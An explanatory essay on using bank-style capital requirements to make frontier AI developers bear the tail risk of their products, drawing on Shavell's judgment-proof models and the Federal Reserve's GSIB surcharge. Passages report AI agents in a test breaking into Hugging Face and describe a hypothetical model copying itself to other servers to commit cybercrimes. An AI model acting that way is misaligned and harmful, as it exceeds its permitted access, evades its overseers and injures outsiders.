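# Capital requirements as a way to make AI companies pay for the tail risk of their products

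## What a capital requirement is and why it is proposed for AI companies

A capital requirement is the minimum capital a company must have to operate. Capital here means funding from the owners that absorbs losses before any creditor or victim goes unpaid. Banks and insurers have had to meet such requirements for decades, and after the 2008 financial crisis regulators made the rules for banks much stricter through an international agreement called Basel III. A few writers now propose similar requirements for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They hope that developers will build safer products if dangerous ones cost their owners more.

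### Capital on a balance sheet

The balance sheet of a small AI company with $100 million of assets lists what the company owns on one side and where the money came from on the other.

| What the company owns | | Where the money came from | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data center | $70m | Loans | $80m |
| Bills that customers owe | $20m | Capital | $20m |
| Cash | $10m | | |
| Total | $100m | Total | $100m |

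Suppose a court orders the company to pay $15 million for damage its product caused. The company uses its $10 million of cash and sells $5 million of chips. That leaves $85 million of assets against $80 million of loans, so the owners' stake falls from $20 million to $5 million and nobody else loses anything. If the damages were $30 million, the company would owe $110 million in total but have only $100 million of assets. The owners would lose everything and $10 million would still go unpaid. If the lenders have first claim on the assets, the victims bear that whole $10 million, which is the uncovered harm.

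If a regulator requires $50 million of capital, the company can hold the same chips and cash, shown on the left side of the table, but it must fund them with $50 million of loans and $50 million from its owners. The $30 million judgment then leaves the owners with $20 million, and everyone the company owes gets paid.

Capital is a source of funds that a company can spend, on chips for example, although people often talk as if it were cash set aside. Even the most direct proposal for AI describes banks as placing capital at the central bank in case a risk goes wrong. The money banks keep there is reserves, an asset useful for meeting withdrawals, while capital is on the other side of the balance sheet. Mendonca and Baily (2026), in *Lenny Mendonca & Martin Neil Baily see looming worker displacement*, describe what the largest banks must have since 2008 as equity plus long-term debt that regulators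 can write down, both of which are sources of funds. Confusing capital with cash makes the rule look more expensive than it is, since a $50 million requirement does not take $50 million out of the business. It also exaggerates the protection the rule gives, because a company can have ample capital and still lack the cash to pay a victim this month.

### Expected loss, unexpected loss and the tail

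How much capital is enough depends on the losses that might come. Imagine an AI product that runs for 1,000 years under unchanged conditions, with these results:

| Loss in the year | Number of years | Contribution to the yearly average |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 900 | $0 |
| $10m | 90 | $0.9m |
| $100m | 9 | $0.9m |
| $2,000m | 1 | $2.0m |

Expected loss is the average loss per year, with each possible loss weighted by its probability. Here it is $3.8 million. Value-at-risk is the loss that the company exceeds only with a stated small probability. If that probability is one in 1,000, value-at-risk is $100 million, because only one year in the table is worse. Unexpected loss is value-at-risk minus expected loss, or $96.2 million. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the years that exceed value-at-risk, which is $2 billion here because there is only one such year. At the looser standard of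 one in 100, value-at-risk drops to $10 million and expected shortfall to $290 million, the average of the ten worst years.

The last row is the tail risk, and it accounts for more than half of the expected loss. Value-at-risk does not reflect it, which is a serious flaw in a rule meant for rare disasters. If the loss in the worst year were ten times larger, at $20 billion, the expected loss would rise to $21.8 million, but value-at-risk would stay at $100 million.

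A bank that lends to thousands of households knows that some of them will default every year. It covers the average loss through its interest rates and through provisions, which are amounts it deducts from profit ahead of time for loans likely to go bad. It holds capital for years when far more households default than usual. The Basel formula for credit risk, which applies to banks that use their own risk estimates, sets capital at the loss a bank would exceed once in 1,000 years, minus the average loss. Insurers also hold capital for unusually bad years. As LawAI, a legal research institute, points out, an insurer must hold larger capital buffers when its losses are highly volatile, so two lines of business with the same average claims can need very different amounts of capital.

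### Harm that falls on outsiders

A bank bears the losses on its own bad loans, so nobody has to make it care about its average losses, but much of the harm an AI developer's systems do falls on other people. Economists call this an externality, a cost that one party creates and another bears. The National's *Why the hubbub about AI is nothing new* (2026) illustrates the idea with an example from Arthur Cecil Pigou, the British economist who developed it, in which a factory's smoke drifts over neighboring homes and the cost never appears in the factory's accounts.

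A clear case from the AI industry came in July 2026, during OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lina Khan's *Slippery slop* cites the hack as a reason for state and federal enforcers to use existing laws against AI executives. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

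Hugging Face suffered third-party harm, meaning harm to someone who is neither the AI company's customer nor its investor. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) calls this a non-product accident. Seven months before the attack, it gave a similar hypothetical example, in which a model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes. The paper distinguishes these from product accidents because customers can punish a dangerous product by paying less for it or going elsewhere. Outsiders can't, so the law has to do more to protect them. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were in a test, so a capital charge that covered only products on sale would have missed them.

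One legal answer to externalities is strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, whereas negligence law usually requires the victim to show that the company was careless. Vox's *Can the courts save us from dangerous AI?* gives blasting rock with explosives as the standard example of an activity subject to strict liability. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill, would apply strict liability to frontier developers when an AI model causes catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage.

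In principle, strict liability makes the company bear the full cost of such a disaster, but a company cannot pay more than it has. Lawyers call this the judgment-proof problem. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a policy analyst, who describes catastrophic risks as externalities "often dwarfing the balance sheet of any individual firm." A capital requirement is one way to increase the assets that victims can claim against.

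### More at stake, and a cost every year

Capital can change a company's behavior in two ways, and most disagreements about capital requirements arise because writers have different ones in mind.

The first is that owners have more to lose when harm occurs. Suppose the earlier company, with $100 million of assets, has a product with a 2% chance each year of doing $60 million of damage, and a safety measure would cut that chance to 1%. The measure is worth $0.6 million a year to society. Owners with $20 million of capital can lose only $20 million, so it is worth $0.2 million a year to them. With $50 million of capital, it is worth $0.5 million. If the measure costs $0.4 million a year, only the owners with $50 million of capital will buy it.

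The second way is through the carrying cost, which is what owners pay each year to fund the business with required capital instead of cheaper funding. If lenders accept 6% interest and shareholders expect a 12% return, replacing $30 million of loans with capital costs the owners an extra $1.8 million a year. (The true gap is probably smaller, since shareholders in a company with less debt bear less risk and should accept a lower return.) If the regulator will reduce the requirement from $50 million to $30 million once the company adopts the safety measure, adopting it saves the owners $1.2 million a year, whether or not an accident ever happens.

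These incentives fail under different conditions. Having more at stake matters only if a court would make the company pay, so a developer with no legal liability has no more reason for care than before, however much capital it holds. The carrying cost works without a lawsuit or an accident, but only if the regulator can tell a risky product from a safe one. If the requirement stays the same whatever the company does, it makes AI more expensive without rewarding any precaution. The owners' stake is also limited to what they have in the company, whereas a regulator could in principle set the yearly cost to reflect harms far larger than the company could pay. A company that has raised nearly all its money by selling shares may already meet the requirement, in which case the carrying cost is zero.

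Bank regulators want banks to survive bad years, and the carrying cost of capital is mostly an unwelcome side effect. Using capital to charge an AI developer for the expected cost of its failures makes that carrying cost the purpose of the rule, but the banking formulas don't set it equal to the expected loss. The product in the loss table has an expected loss of $3.8 million a year, and bank-style capital against its unexpected loss would be $96.2 million. If capital costs six percentage points more than debt, the owners pay about $5.8 million a year for it; if the gap is two points, they pay $1.9 million. A regulator who wants the carrying cost to match the expected harm has to choose the amount of capital for that purpose.

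### Who has proposed it

Little has been written about capital requirements for AI developers. The most direct proposal is a short online essay from 2026 by a former investment-bank trader who now works on explainable AI. It compares frontier developers to trading desks before 2008, and notes that the developers' safety researchers depend for their pay on the company they are supposed to restrain. It proposes a requirement in the style of Basel III that grows with the risk of misalignment, meaning that a system acts on aims its makers did not intend, and sketches charges as a percentage of revenue. The essay does not settle how to measure that risk, does not derive the charge from an expected loss, and does not consistently distinguish capital from reserves.

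One reader of the essay objected that banks face capital rules because they pose direct financial risks, while people who worry about AI mostly fear for lives and livelihoods. The author agreed that harms to lives and livelihoods matter more, but replied that money is probably the only leverage readily available to policymakers. That answer is fair for harms that courts already put a price on, including deaths, but weaker for harms so severe that no courts would survive them.

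Academic work discusses related ideas but does not develop a proposal for capital requirements for AI companies. In a footnote, Trout mentions asset requirements as an alternative to mandatory insurance and reports that economic theory is divided on which works better. Trout's earlier paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposes that developers pay the government an indemnity fee priced to their risk. This fee charges developers directly for expected harm and does not require them to hold capital. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) also treats AI risk as a cost that markets fail to price, but the tools it proposes are insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence.

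Some proposals use the vocabulary of bank capital without requiring companies to set money aside. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, wants developers to post "buffers" that grow with a model's computing power, autonomy and reach, as bank capital grows with risk. These buffers are operational controls such as network isolation and independent audits. Mendonca and Baily also deliberately propose operational requirements instead of capital. They argue that no post-2008 financial regulation tool carries over directly, because banks hold financial assets that supervisors can value and stress-test, while AI systems rely on training data, model weights and computing capacity. They would therefore require critical AI providers to prove that they have backup systems and that customers could switch to a substitute. These requirements suit their goal of keeping the financial system stable,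 but would not help an outsider with a claim for damages.

A capital rule would fit most easily into a regime that regulates the developer as a whole, since products don't have balance sheets. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for such a regime and cite financial services and insurance as precedents, but they leave its substantive requirements open. Lawfare describes another proposal that draws on finance. It would create an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop it.

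*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, objects that capital requirements, like insurance, bonds and compensation funds, assume someone can pay for the harm afterward, and nobody can pay for an existential catastrophe. This is a sound objection to using capital requirements to compensate victims or to deter owners by what they would lose. It is weaker when the aim is to make the company bear the cost of holding capital, which it pays before anything goes wrong. But a regulator must then estimate the probability and cost of a disaster that has never happened.

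## Why companies with limited assets pay too little for harm

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The opinion piece in Common Dreams calls it a privilege that the state grants on the premise that insurance, regulation or compensation will deal with the harm a company does to others. That premise fails when the harm exceeds the company's assets. The Harvard economist Steven Shavell, in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), was the first to model how companies behave in that situation. In one of his examples, an electric utility with $100 million of assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses, because an accident can cost the utility no more than $100 million.

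### How limited assets weaken care

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, extends the model to rules about assets. A company chooses whether to enter an activity that earns it a gain g, and how much to spend on care, x. An accident does harm h with probability p(x), which falls as the company takes more care, though each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. The total cost to society is

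x + p(x)h

The best level of care, x*, minimizes this sum. At that level, the last dollar of care reduces expected harm by one dollar. The company should enter the activity only if its gain is at least x* + p(x*)h.

Under strict liability the company owes the full h, but it can pay only its assets, y. So it chooses care to minimize

x + p(x)min(y, h)

where min(y, h) is the smaller of the two amounts. If y is at least h, the two sums are identical and the company does what is best for society. If y is smaller, the company stops spending on care too early, since each accident it prevents saves it only y. How much too early depends on p(x). If the probability of an accident is inversely proportional to spending on care, for instance, care rises with the square root of assets. A company with assets of 1% of the harm then spends a tenth of what it should, and accidents are ten times as likely.

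The people in Shavell's model have no debts, so their assets equal their capital. If a company has loans, its owners can lose only its capital, so for them y means capital.

Shavell gives the example of a person with $100,000 of assets who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the person expects to pay only $1,000. A precaution that lowers the probability by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $1,000 to society but only $100 to the person who would have to take it.

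Suppose an AI developer has $10 billion of assets and a product with a 1% chance each year of doing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer expects to pay only $100 million because it can't pay more than its assets. A safety measure that halves the probability would cost $300 million a year. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the owners only $50 million, so they wouldn't buy it.

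Suppose also that the product earns $700 million a year before safety costs and damages. Even with the measure, it costs society $800 million a year ($300 million for the measure and $500 million in remaining expected harm), so nobody should sell it. The owners sell it without the measure and expect to keep $600 million a year. With $60 billion at stake, they would find the measure worth buying but would still sell the product. They would stop selling it only if they had more than $80 billion at stake.

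Shavell showed in 1986 that the problem is milder under negligence law, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts treat the safety measure as reasonable care, buying it removes the developer's entire expected payment instead of half, and owners with $30 billion at stake would buy it. But the developer would then sell the product regardless of its wealth, since it would pay $300 million for the measure and victims would bear the remaining $500 million of expected harm. Courts must also know what reasonable care is under this rule, which is hard with a technology this new.

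### Who a requirement keeps out

In Shavell's 2005 model, companies can't add to their assets, so a minimum asset requirement works only by keeping the poorest ones out. Those companies would have taken the least care and had the least reason to stay out by choice. The requirement doesn't change how much care the remaining companies take, because a company with $80 billion at stake still has the same amount to lose.

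A capital requirement also excludes some companies that ought to operate. In one of Shavell's examples, put here in millions of dollars, an activity has a 10% chance of doing $100 million of harm whatever anyone does, so the expected harm is $10 million. Two-thirds of companies would gain $5 million from the activity and should stay out. The other third would gain $15 million and should enter. Companies with less than $50 million of assets expect to pay less than $5 million, so without a requirement all of them enter. The best requirement is $50 million. It keeps out the low-gain companies, because any with enough assets to meet it would expect to pay at least the $5 million they would gain. But it also excludes every high-gain company with less than $50 million. Raising the requirement to $100 million would exclude more high-gain companies without affecting the low-gain ones, which already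 stay out.

Shavell proves that the best requirement is always below the full harm. A company that could pay for 99% of the harm already has nearly the right incentives, so excluding it does almost no good and loses whatever it would have contributed. He also shows that a requirement is worthwhile only if the average gain from the activity is smaller than the expected harm when nobody takes care. Someone who expects enormous gains from AI could cite this condition to argue against any requirement.

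That objection is much weaker if companies can raise more money. Shavell contrasts his model with the economist Rohan Pitchford's 1995 model, in which owners respond to an asset requirement by investing more capital. The company then takes more care because it has more to lose. In *Minimum Asset Requirements* (2002), an earlier version of his paper, Shavell agrees that the best requirement is higher when a sound company can find more investors, since the rule no longer has to shut it out.

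Pitchford's assumption describes AI developers better than the assumption of a fixed stock of assets does, but new capital costs money. The developer in the example above would need another $50 billion in capital before it would buy the safety measure. If capital costs two percentage points more than other funding, the extra cost is $1 billion a year, which is more than the product earns. A developer would raise the money only if it had many such products or wanted the money for other reasons.

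In both models, care makes accidents rarer. But some precautions make accidents less harmful instead, such as a system that lets a developer quickly shut down a misbehaving model. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, rework Shavell's model for this case and find that a company takes either full care or none. Suppose an accident has a fixed 1% chance of happening, and $50 million of precautions would reduce the harm from $100 billion to $10 billion. A company with $12 billion could pay for the smaller accident in full. But it expects to spend $150 million with precautions and only $120 million, or 1% of its assets, without them. It takes no precautions until it has $15 billion. The best requirement can therefore be higher than the harm a careful company would do, which Shavell's result rules out. A regulator who considered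 only the damage a well-run developer might cause could set the amount too low.

### Customers and outsiders

Shavell's 2002 paper also finds that the effect of an asset requirement depends on who the victims are. When they are strangers to the company, a requirement can help for the reasons above and by bringing the product's price closer to its full cost, so that people buy less of it. He finds that a requirement generally does harm when the victims are the company's own customers.

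Suppose a business wants an AI agent to handle its payments. The agent has a 1% chance each year of losing the business $10 million, and the developer could pay back only $4 million. If the business knows this, it expects to bear $60,000 a year in uncompensated losses, so it will pay $60,000 a year less for the agent than if the developer could pay in full. The developer therefore bears the whole expected harm of $100,000 a year, through $40,000 in expected damages and $60,000 in lost revenue. It already has a full incentive to take care, so an asset requirement could only keep it out of the market.

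If customers can't see how careful a developer is, the developer can't charge more for being careful, and a poorly funded one takes too little care. Even then, according to Shavell, a capital requirement does harm, because customers know that poorly funded sellers carry more risk and buy from them only if the product is worth it anyway. Companies also can't easily hide how little they have, because richer competitors gain by publishing certified accounts and customers infer that companies that publish nothing have less. Shavell allows one exception, when nobody can verify assets and careless sellers scare customers away from careful ones. But a regulator that can check assets well enough to enforce a requirement could publish its findings instead.

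These results depend on customers estimating the risk correctly on average. Trout thinks that people can judge the everyday reliability of AI products fairly well, because public benchmarks measure how often models state falsehoods as fact, but that businesses struggle to foresee the effects of deploying AI widely. If businesses underestimate the risk, they demand too small a discount, and there is again a case for a capital requirement.

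Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* lists several severe but insurable AI losses, which fall on different sides of Shavell's line. The table also includes two other losses that have already led to lawsuits.

| Harm | Who suffers it | Case for a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| An agent makes payments its business user never authorized | The customer | Weak, if customers understand the risk |
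| A robot injures a customer's workers | The customer's employees | Partial, since the customer may owe them compensation and want a lower price |
| A cyberattack using AI spreads through a shared supplier | Mostly outsiders | Strong, if courts hold the developer liable |
| Agents in a test break into another company | Outsiders | Strong |
| A developer trains a model on pirated books | Authors, who are outsiders | Strong for future conduct, if damages could exceed what the developer can pay |

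The harms that people fear most from AI, such as attacks with engineered viruses, fall almost entirely on outsiders. A regulator who accepts Shavell's result would therefore base the capital requirement on harm to outsiders and leave most ordinary product failures to contracts and prices. But this would not reserve the capital for outsiders, because capital absorbs every loss, including refunds to customers.

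### Whether AI developers can pay

A company is judgment-proof only in relation to a harm of a certain size. Trout tested AI developers in 2025 against a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed easily, with net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars each. (A court can normally reach those assets only if the parent company is liable, and a group can put a risky business in a subsidiary with little money of its own.)

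Trout judged that many of the start-ups would fail. Their assets were mostly software, reputation and skilled staff, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy. Investors valued the French developer Mistral at about $6 billion, and its annualized revenue was about $30 million. They valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, and its annualized revenue was about $2 billion. OpenAI had a valuation of $300 billion but had reportedly lost $5 billion in 2024. Trout thought Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to raise the money after a disaster if investors didn't panic. Elon Musk's xAI looked somewhat safer because of its chips and Musk's wealth, though limited liability would prevent victims from claiming most of that wealth.

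For Anthropic those figures are now badly out of date. It had $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments on September 30, 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It had almost the same amount three months earlier, when Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies other than banks with more, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Its initial public offering in November should bring it about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and it raised another $26 billion in a private sale. Together that makes about $237 billion, minus whatever it has spent since September, and a $20 billion judgment would take less than a tenth of it.

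But Anthropic has promised to spend far more money than it has. The Tech Portal puts its purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, at about $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Anthropic must pay for much of this whether or not it uses the capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver, about 1.5 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade.

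These commitments matter to victims because suppliers with broken contracts would compete with them for the developer's assets in a bankruptcy. Suppose a failed developer has $150 billion left and owes $100 billion to victims and $400 billion to suppliers. If all claims rank equally, each gets 30 cents on the dollar, although $150 billion would have been enough to pay the victims in full. Suppliers could reduce their claims by renting the computing capacity to someone else, but a disaster that ruined a leading developer might also ruin the market for that capacity. Accounting rules keep most such commitments off the balance sheet until delivery, so a capital requirement based on the balance sheet alone would miss them.

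The balance sheet can also make a developer look weaker than it is. By June 30 Anthropic had an accumulated deficit of $132.9 billion, but thezvi points out that $113.2 billion of this came from revaluing convertible notes and other instruments, mainly because the company had become more valuable. The notes counted as debt until they converted into shares. A regulator who used the published accounts without adjustment would have treated this rise in the company's value as a loss of capital.

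OpenAI has published nothing comparable. Its filing for a share offering is confidential, and its chief executive has ruled out a listing in 2026. The best public figures are a year old. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had raised $60 billion and had insured itself for up to $300 million against emerging AI risks, though sources disagreed about the amount. Cover of $300 million would be 1.5% of the liability in Trout's test. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits, and Anthropic was paying part of a $1.5 billion settlement with authors from its own funds.

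Insurance may not cover the damages a company can't pay after a disaster. In its IPO filing, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Anthropic can very probably pay $20 billion today, while many smaller developers still cannot, and OpenAI's position is unclear. But Trout chose $20 billion because insurers could cover it, and a disaster could do more harm than that. If the harm were $1 trillion, Anthropic's $237 billion would cover less than a quarter of it, even if its suppliers claimed none of that money. A $20 billion requirement would change little for the richest developers and might force a company like Mistral out of the business. To give the richest developers more at stake, the requirement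 would have to be hundreds of billions.

Trout also doubts that limited assets are the main problem. He thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. In his view, the race for market share distorts their decisions more, because start-up founders worry more about falling behind than about a rare disaster. He also points out that the standard model counts only current assets and ignores future profits. His doubts are a problem for any plan to make developers careful simply by giving their owners more to lose. They matter less for a charge that a company can reduce by making its product safer, since even a company racing for market share wants to cut its costs.

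### The prospect of a government rescue

Even a company that could pay for a disaster may expect the government to help. Trout calls this charity hazard, and thinks it could arise in AI if a disaster were large enough to force an emergency response and the government considered the industry vital to the economy or national security. Officials of both American parties increasingly do consider it vital. Besides bailing the company out, the government might contain the damage at public expense, pay the victims itself, or give the company cheap loans and generous contracts afterward. Trout briefly examined the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and found little such help, although the companies did rely on the government's emergency services. He adds that a disaster might instead bring a regulatory backlash, and companies that expect one have less reason to count on help.

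A government rescue leaves the owners with less at stake if the government compensates victims and lets the owners keep their shares. They have as much at stake as before if it recovers the money from the company or lets them lose everything before it steps in. Suppose the owners in the earlier example expect the first kind of rescue half the time. The safety measure prevents $500 million of expected harm a year, but it now saves them at most $250 million, even if the company has the full $100 billion needed to pay for an accident. They will not spend $300 million on it, and no capital requirement, however large, will change that. A lower capital charge in return for adopting the measure still could, because they would get that saving whether or not an accident happens.

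## Setting the amount so that a company pays the expected cost of its failures

For a capital requirement to work as a price, the regulator has to set it so that the owners' expected damages plus their carrying cost equal the expected harm. The carrying cost then makes up for the damages the company could never pay.

### The pricing condition

Let H be the harm the company does in a year, which is zero in most years, and let K be its capital. If each dollar of capital has a carrying cost of s a year, the owners expect to pay

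E[min(H, K)] + sK

where E[ ] stands for the expected value. The first term is damages, which can't exceed K, and the second is the carrying cost.

Any harm consists of a part that the capital covers and a part that it doesn't, so expected harm is

E[H] = E[min(H, K)] + E[max(H − K, 0)]

The owners therefore pay the full expected harm exactly when

sK = E[max(H − K, 0)]

The yearly carrying cost must equal the expected uncovered harm. If s is above zero, exactly one amount of capital K satisfies this, because as K rises from zero, the carrying cost grows steadily from zero while the expected uncovered harm falls from the full expected harm toward zero.

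The condition assumes strict liability, with damages equal to the harm. It assumes that owners are risk-neutral, meaning that a 1% chance of losing $100 bothers them as much as a certain loss of $1, and that they have no other assets at stake. It also assumes that all of the required capital replaces cheaper funding that the owners would have preferred.

Suppose an AI product has a 1% chance each year of doing $10 billion of harm and a separate 0.1% chance of doing $500 billion. The expected harm is $100 million from the smaller accident plus $500 million from the larger one, or $600 million a year. Any K above $10 billion covers the smaller accident, so the expected uncovered harm is 0.1% of ($500 billion − K). If the annual carrying cost is 3% of K, it equals the expected uncovered harm when K is about $16.1 billion. The owners then pay $484 million a year in carrying cost and expect to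 pay $116 million in damages, for a total of $600 million.

That is less capital than the $20 billion liability that Trout tested AI developers against, and far less than the larger accident would cost. The formula makes the owners pay the expected cost of failures, but if that accident happened, about $484 billion of harm would go uncompensated.

Suppose a safety measure halves the probability of the larger accident. Society gains $250 million a year, but the owners' gain depends on whether the regulator recalculates the requirement.

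| | Capital | Carrying cost per year | Expected damages per year | Owners pay per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the measure | $16.1bn | $484m | $116m | $600m |
| After, with capital recalculated | $8.6bn | $259m | $91m | $350m |
| After, with capital unchanged | $16.1bn | $484m | $108m | $592m |

The owners save the full $250 million if the requirement falls to $8.6 billion, but only $8 million if it stays where it was. In the second case, a measure that costs $100 million a year looks to them like a waste of money. Even a charge that is exactly right when the regulator sets it gives them almost no reason to reduce the tail risk afterward, unless the charge changes with the risk.

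Halving the probability of the smaller accident is worth $50 million a year, and here the owners save all of that in expected damages with no change in the requirement, because their capital covers the accident in full. The regulator doesn't need to know how likely this accident is, because the condition depends only on harms larger than K. Liability can make owners pay for ordinary accidents, so the regulator can concentrate on estimating the tail, which is the hard part.

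The American nuclear industry paid a fee that didn't vary with risk in this way. In return, the government agreed to cover part of the operators' liability. It set the fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. As Trout points out, this can't have encouraged operators to take more care, except in deciding how large a plant to build.

Two changes to the assumptions matter a lot for AI. First, if courts never held the developer liable, the owners would pay only the carrying cost, so the requirement would have to be $20 billion, 3% of which is $600 million. Second, a developer might have plenty of capital without any rule. If the owners would choose $200 billion anyway, a requirement of $16.1 billion costs them nothing, and they expect to pay only $300 million a year in damages. To make them pay the other $300 million, the regulator would have to require about $209.7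 billion, of which only the last $9.7 billion has a carrying cost. The regulator would also have to know how much capital the owners would have chosen without the rule, which nobody can observe once the rule exists.

### How the Federal Reserve sets the surcharge on the largest banks

Bank regulators have already had to base capital requirements on harm to outsiders, because the failure of a very large bank hurts people who never dealt with it. After the 2008 crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act told the Federal Reserve to set stricter capital standards for such banks. The Fed added a surcharge for eight of them, known as global systemically important banks, or GSIBs. Its 2015 white paper, *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge*, explains the method, called expected impact.

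The regulator picks a reference bank, which is large but not large enough to endanger the financial system if it fails. Each GSIB must then have enough capital that

probability of failure × harm from failure

is the same for it as for the reference bank. If its failure would do twice the harm, its probability of failure must be half as high.

To find out how much capital that takes, the staff looked at the returns of the 50 largest American bank companies from 1987 to 2014. They measured these against risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. In the curve they fitted to the worst 5% of results, every additional 2.18 percentage points of loss makes a loss about 2.7 times rarer. Since a bank fails when losses use up its capital, this gives

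surcharge = 2.18 × ln(harm if this bank fails ÷ harm if the reference bank fails)

in percentage points of risk-weighted assets, where ln is the natural logarithm. A bank whose failure would do twice the harm needs about 1.5 points of extra capital, or $15 billion if it has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets. Ten times the harm calls for 5 points.

Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so the Federal Reserve had to measure that ratio but didn't have to put a dollar value on a financial crisis. It uses a score based on features such as a bank's size, complexity and connections to other banks, and assumes that a bank with twice the score would do twice the harm if it failed. *TCH Publishes Research Note on the Methodology* (2016), from The Clearing House, an association of large banks, disputes this assumption and adds that the estimated link between capital and failure is very sensitive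 to choices in the analysis. The banks have an obvious interest, but the Federal Reserve also acknowledges the weakness in its white paper, where it suspects that harm grows faster than the score, which would make the surcharges too low.

People without that interest have made similar complaints about the international version of the method. Jiron, Passmore and Werman, all Federal Reserve staff, note in *An empirical foundation for calibrating the G-SIB surcharge* (2021) that nobody knows how the method's score relates to the actual social loss from a failure. The Basel Committee, which wrote the international version, intends the score to measure the damage a failure would do, not how likely it is.

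The choice of reference bank matters even more than the curve. JPMorgan Chase scored 473 on one of the Federal Reserve's two scales. The formula gives it a surcharge of 2.8 points if the reference score is 130, but 11 points if the reference is a typical bank with $50 billion of assets, which would score 3. The Federal Reserve chose 130, partly to match the international standard. The surcharge therefore depends heavily on a judgment about how much expected harm is acceptable, which the pricing condition does not require.

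The actual rule also replaces the smooth formula with steps. The surcharge rises by half a percentage point for each 100 points of score, so a bank in the middle of a step can become somewhat more dangerous without raising its surcharge, while one near the edge has a strong reason to shrink or to look smaller. Banks did both. Jiron and colleagues propose a continuous formula. The Federal Reserve's March proposal, *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), would narrow the steps on one of the two scales.

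The staff considered two other methods. One was to raise each bank's surcharge until the cost to society of another dollar of capital equaled the benefit. An international study had found that a general capital requirement of 13% of risk-weighted assets would maximize net benefits, which could justify a surcharge of up to 6 percentage points. The staff thought this method required more precision for individual banks than anyone could achieve, and it didn't follow directly from the law's instruction to reduce risks to financial stability.

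The other rejected method came closest to the pricing condition. Lenders charge a very large bank less interest if they expect the government to rescue it, and the Federal Reserve could have set the surcharge so that the carrying cost of the extra capital canceled this advantage. Its staff decided that they could not estimate the advantage, or the relative cost of capital and debt, precisely enough. A regulator who wanted to price AI risk through the carrying cost would also have trouble estimating the relative cost of capital and debt.

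A regulator could instead use expected impact for AI developers, but only in part. A bank's failure is the harmful event, and capital makes it less likely by absorbing losses. But an AI accident does its damage whether or not the developer survives, and more capital makes an accident less likely only if it changes what the owners do. A regulator could still compare developers. If one developer's worst accident would do ten times the harm of another's, the regulator could require it to be a tenth as likely, without putting a dollar value on either accident. However, this would be a safety standard, and the developer would pay nothing for the expected harm that remained.

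The logarithm may not apply to AI companies either. In the Federal Reserve's curve, each halving of the probability of failure takes another 1.5 points of capital. If the probability that AI losses exceed some amount is inversely proportional to that amount, a company has to double its total capital each time it halves its probability of failure.

### A tax on expected losses

Some economists would charge banks for the harm directly. Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring Systemic Risk*, model banks that choose how much capital to raise and what risks to take. Because of limited liability, the owners ignore two costs: the losses that the government covers when their own bank fails, and the damage to the economy when the banking system as a whole runs short of capital. The best tax on a bank charges for both. Apart from a constant, it is

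(αg/c) × probability of failure × average shortfall in failure
+ (e/c) × probability of a crisis × average shortfall in a crisis

Here α is the share of the bank's debt the government guarantees, g is what it costs the public to supply a dollar of rescue money, and e is the damage to the economy for each dollar of capital the system lacks in a crisis. The shortfall in a crisis is how far this bank's capital would fall below what it needs. Dividing by c, the owners' cost of capital, lowers the tax when capital is expensive.

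Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing each year with an average shortfall of $5 billion, and the government guarantees half its debt. With g and c both equal to 1, the first part of the tax is $50 million. Suppose also that a crisis has a 1% chance of happening, that the bank would then be $20 billion short, and that each dollar of that shortfall does $2 of damage to the wider economy. The second part is $400 million. Most of the bank's tax therefore comes from the chance that it will be short of capital when other banks are too. The second part counts no damage to the wider economy when a single bank fails in a healthy system, as Barings did in Britain in 1995.

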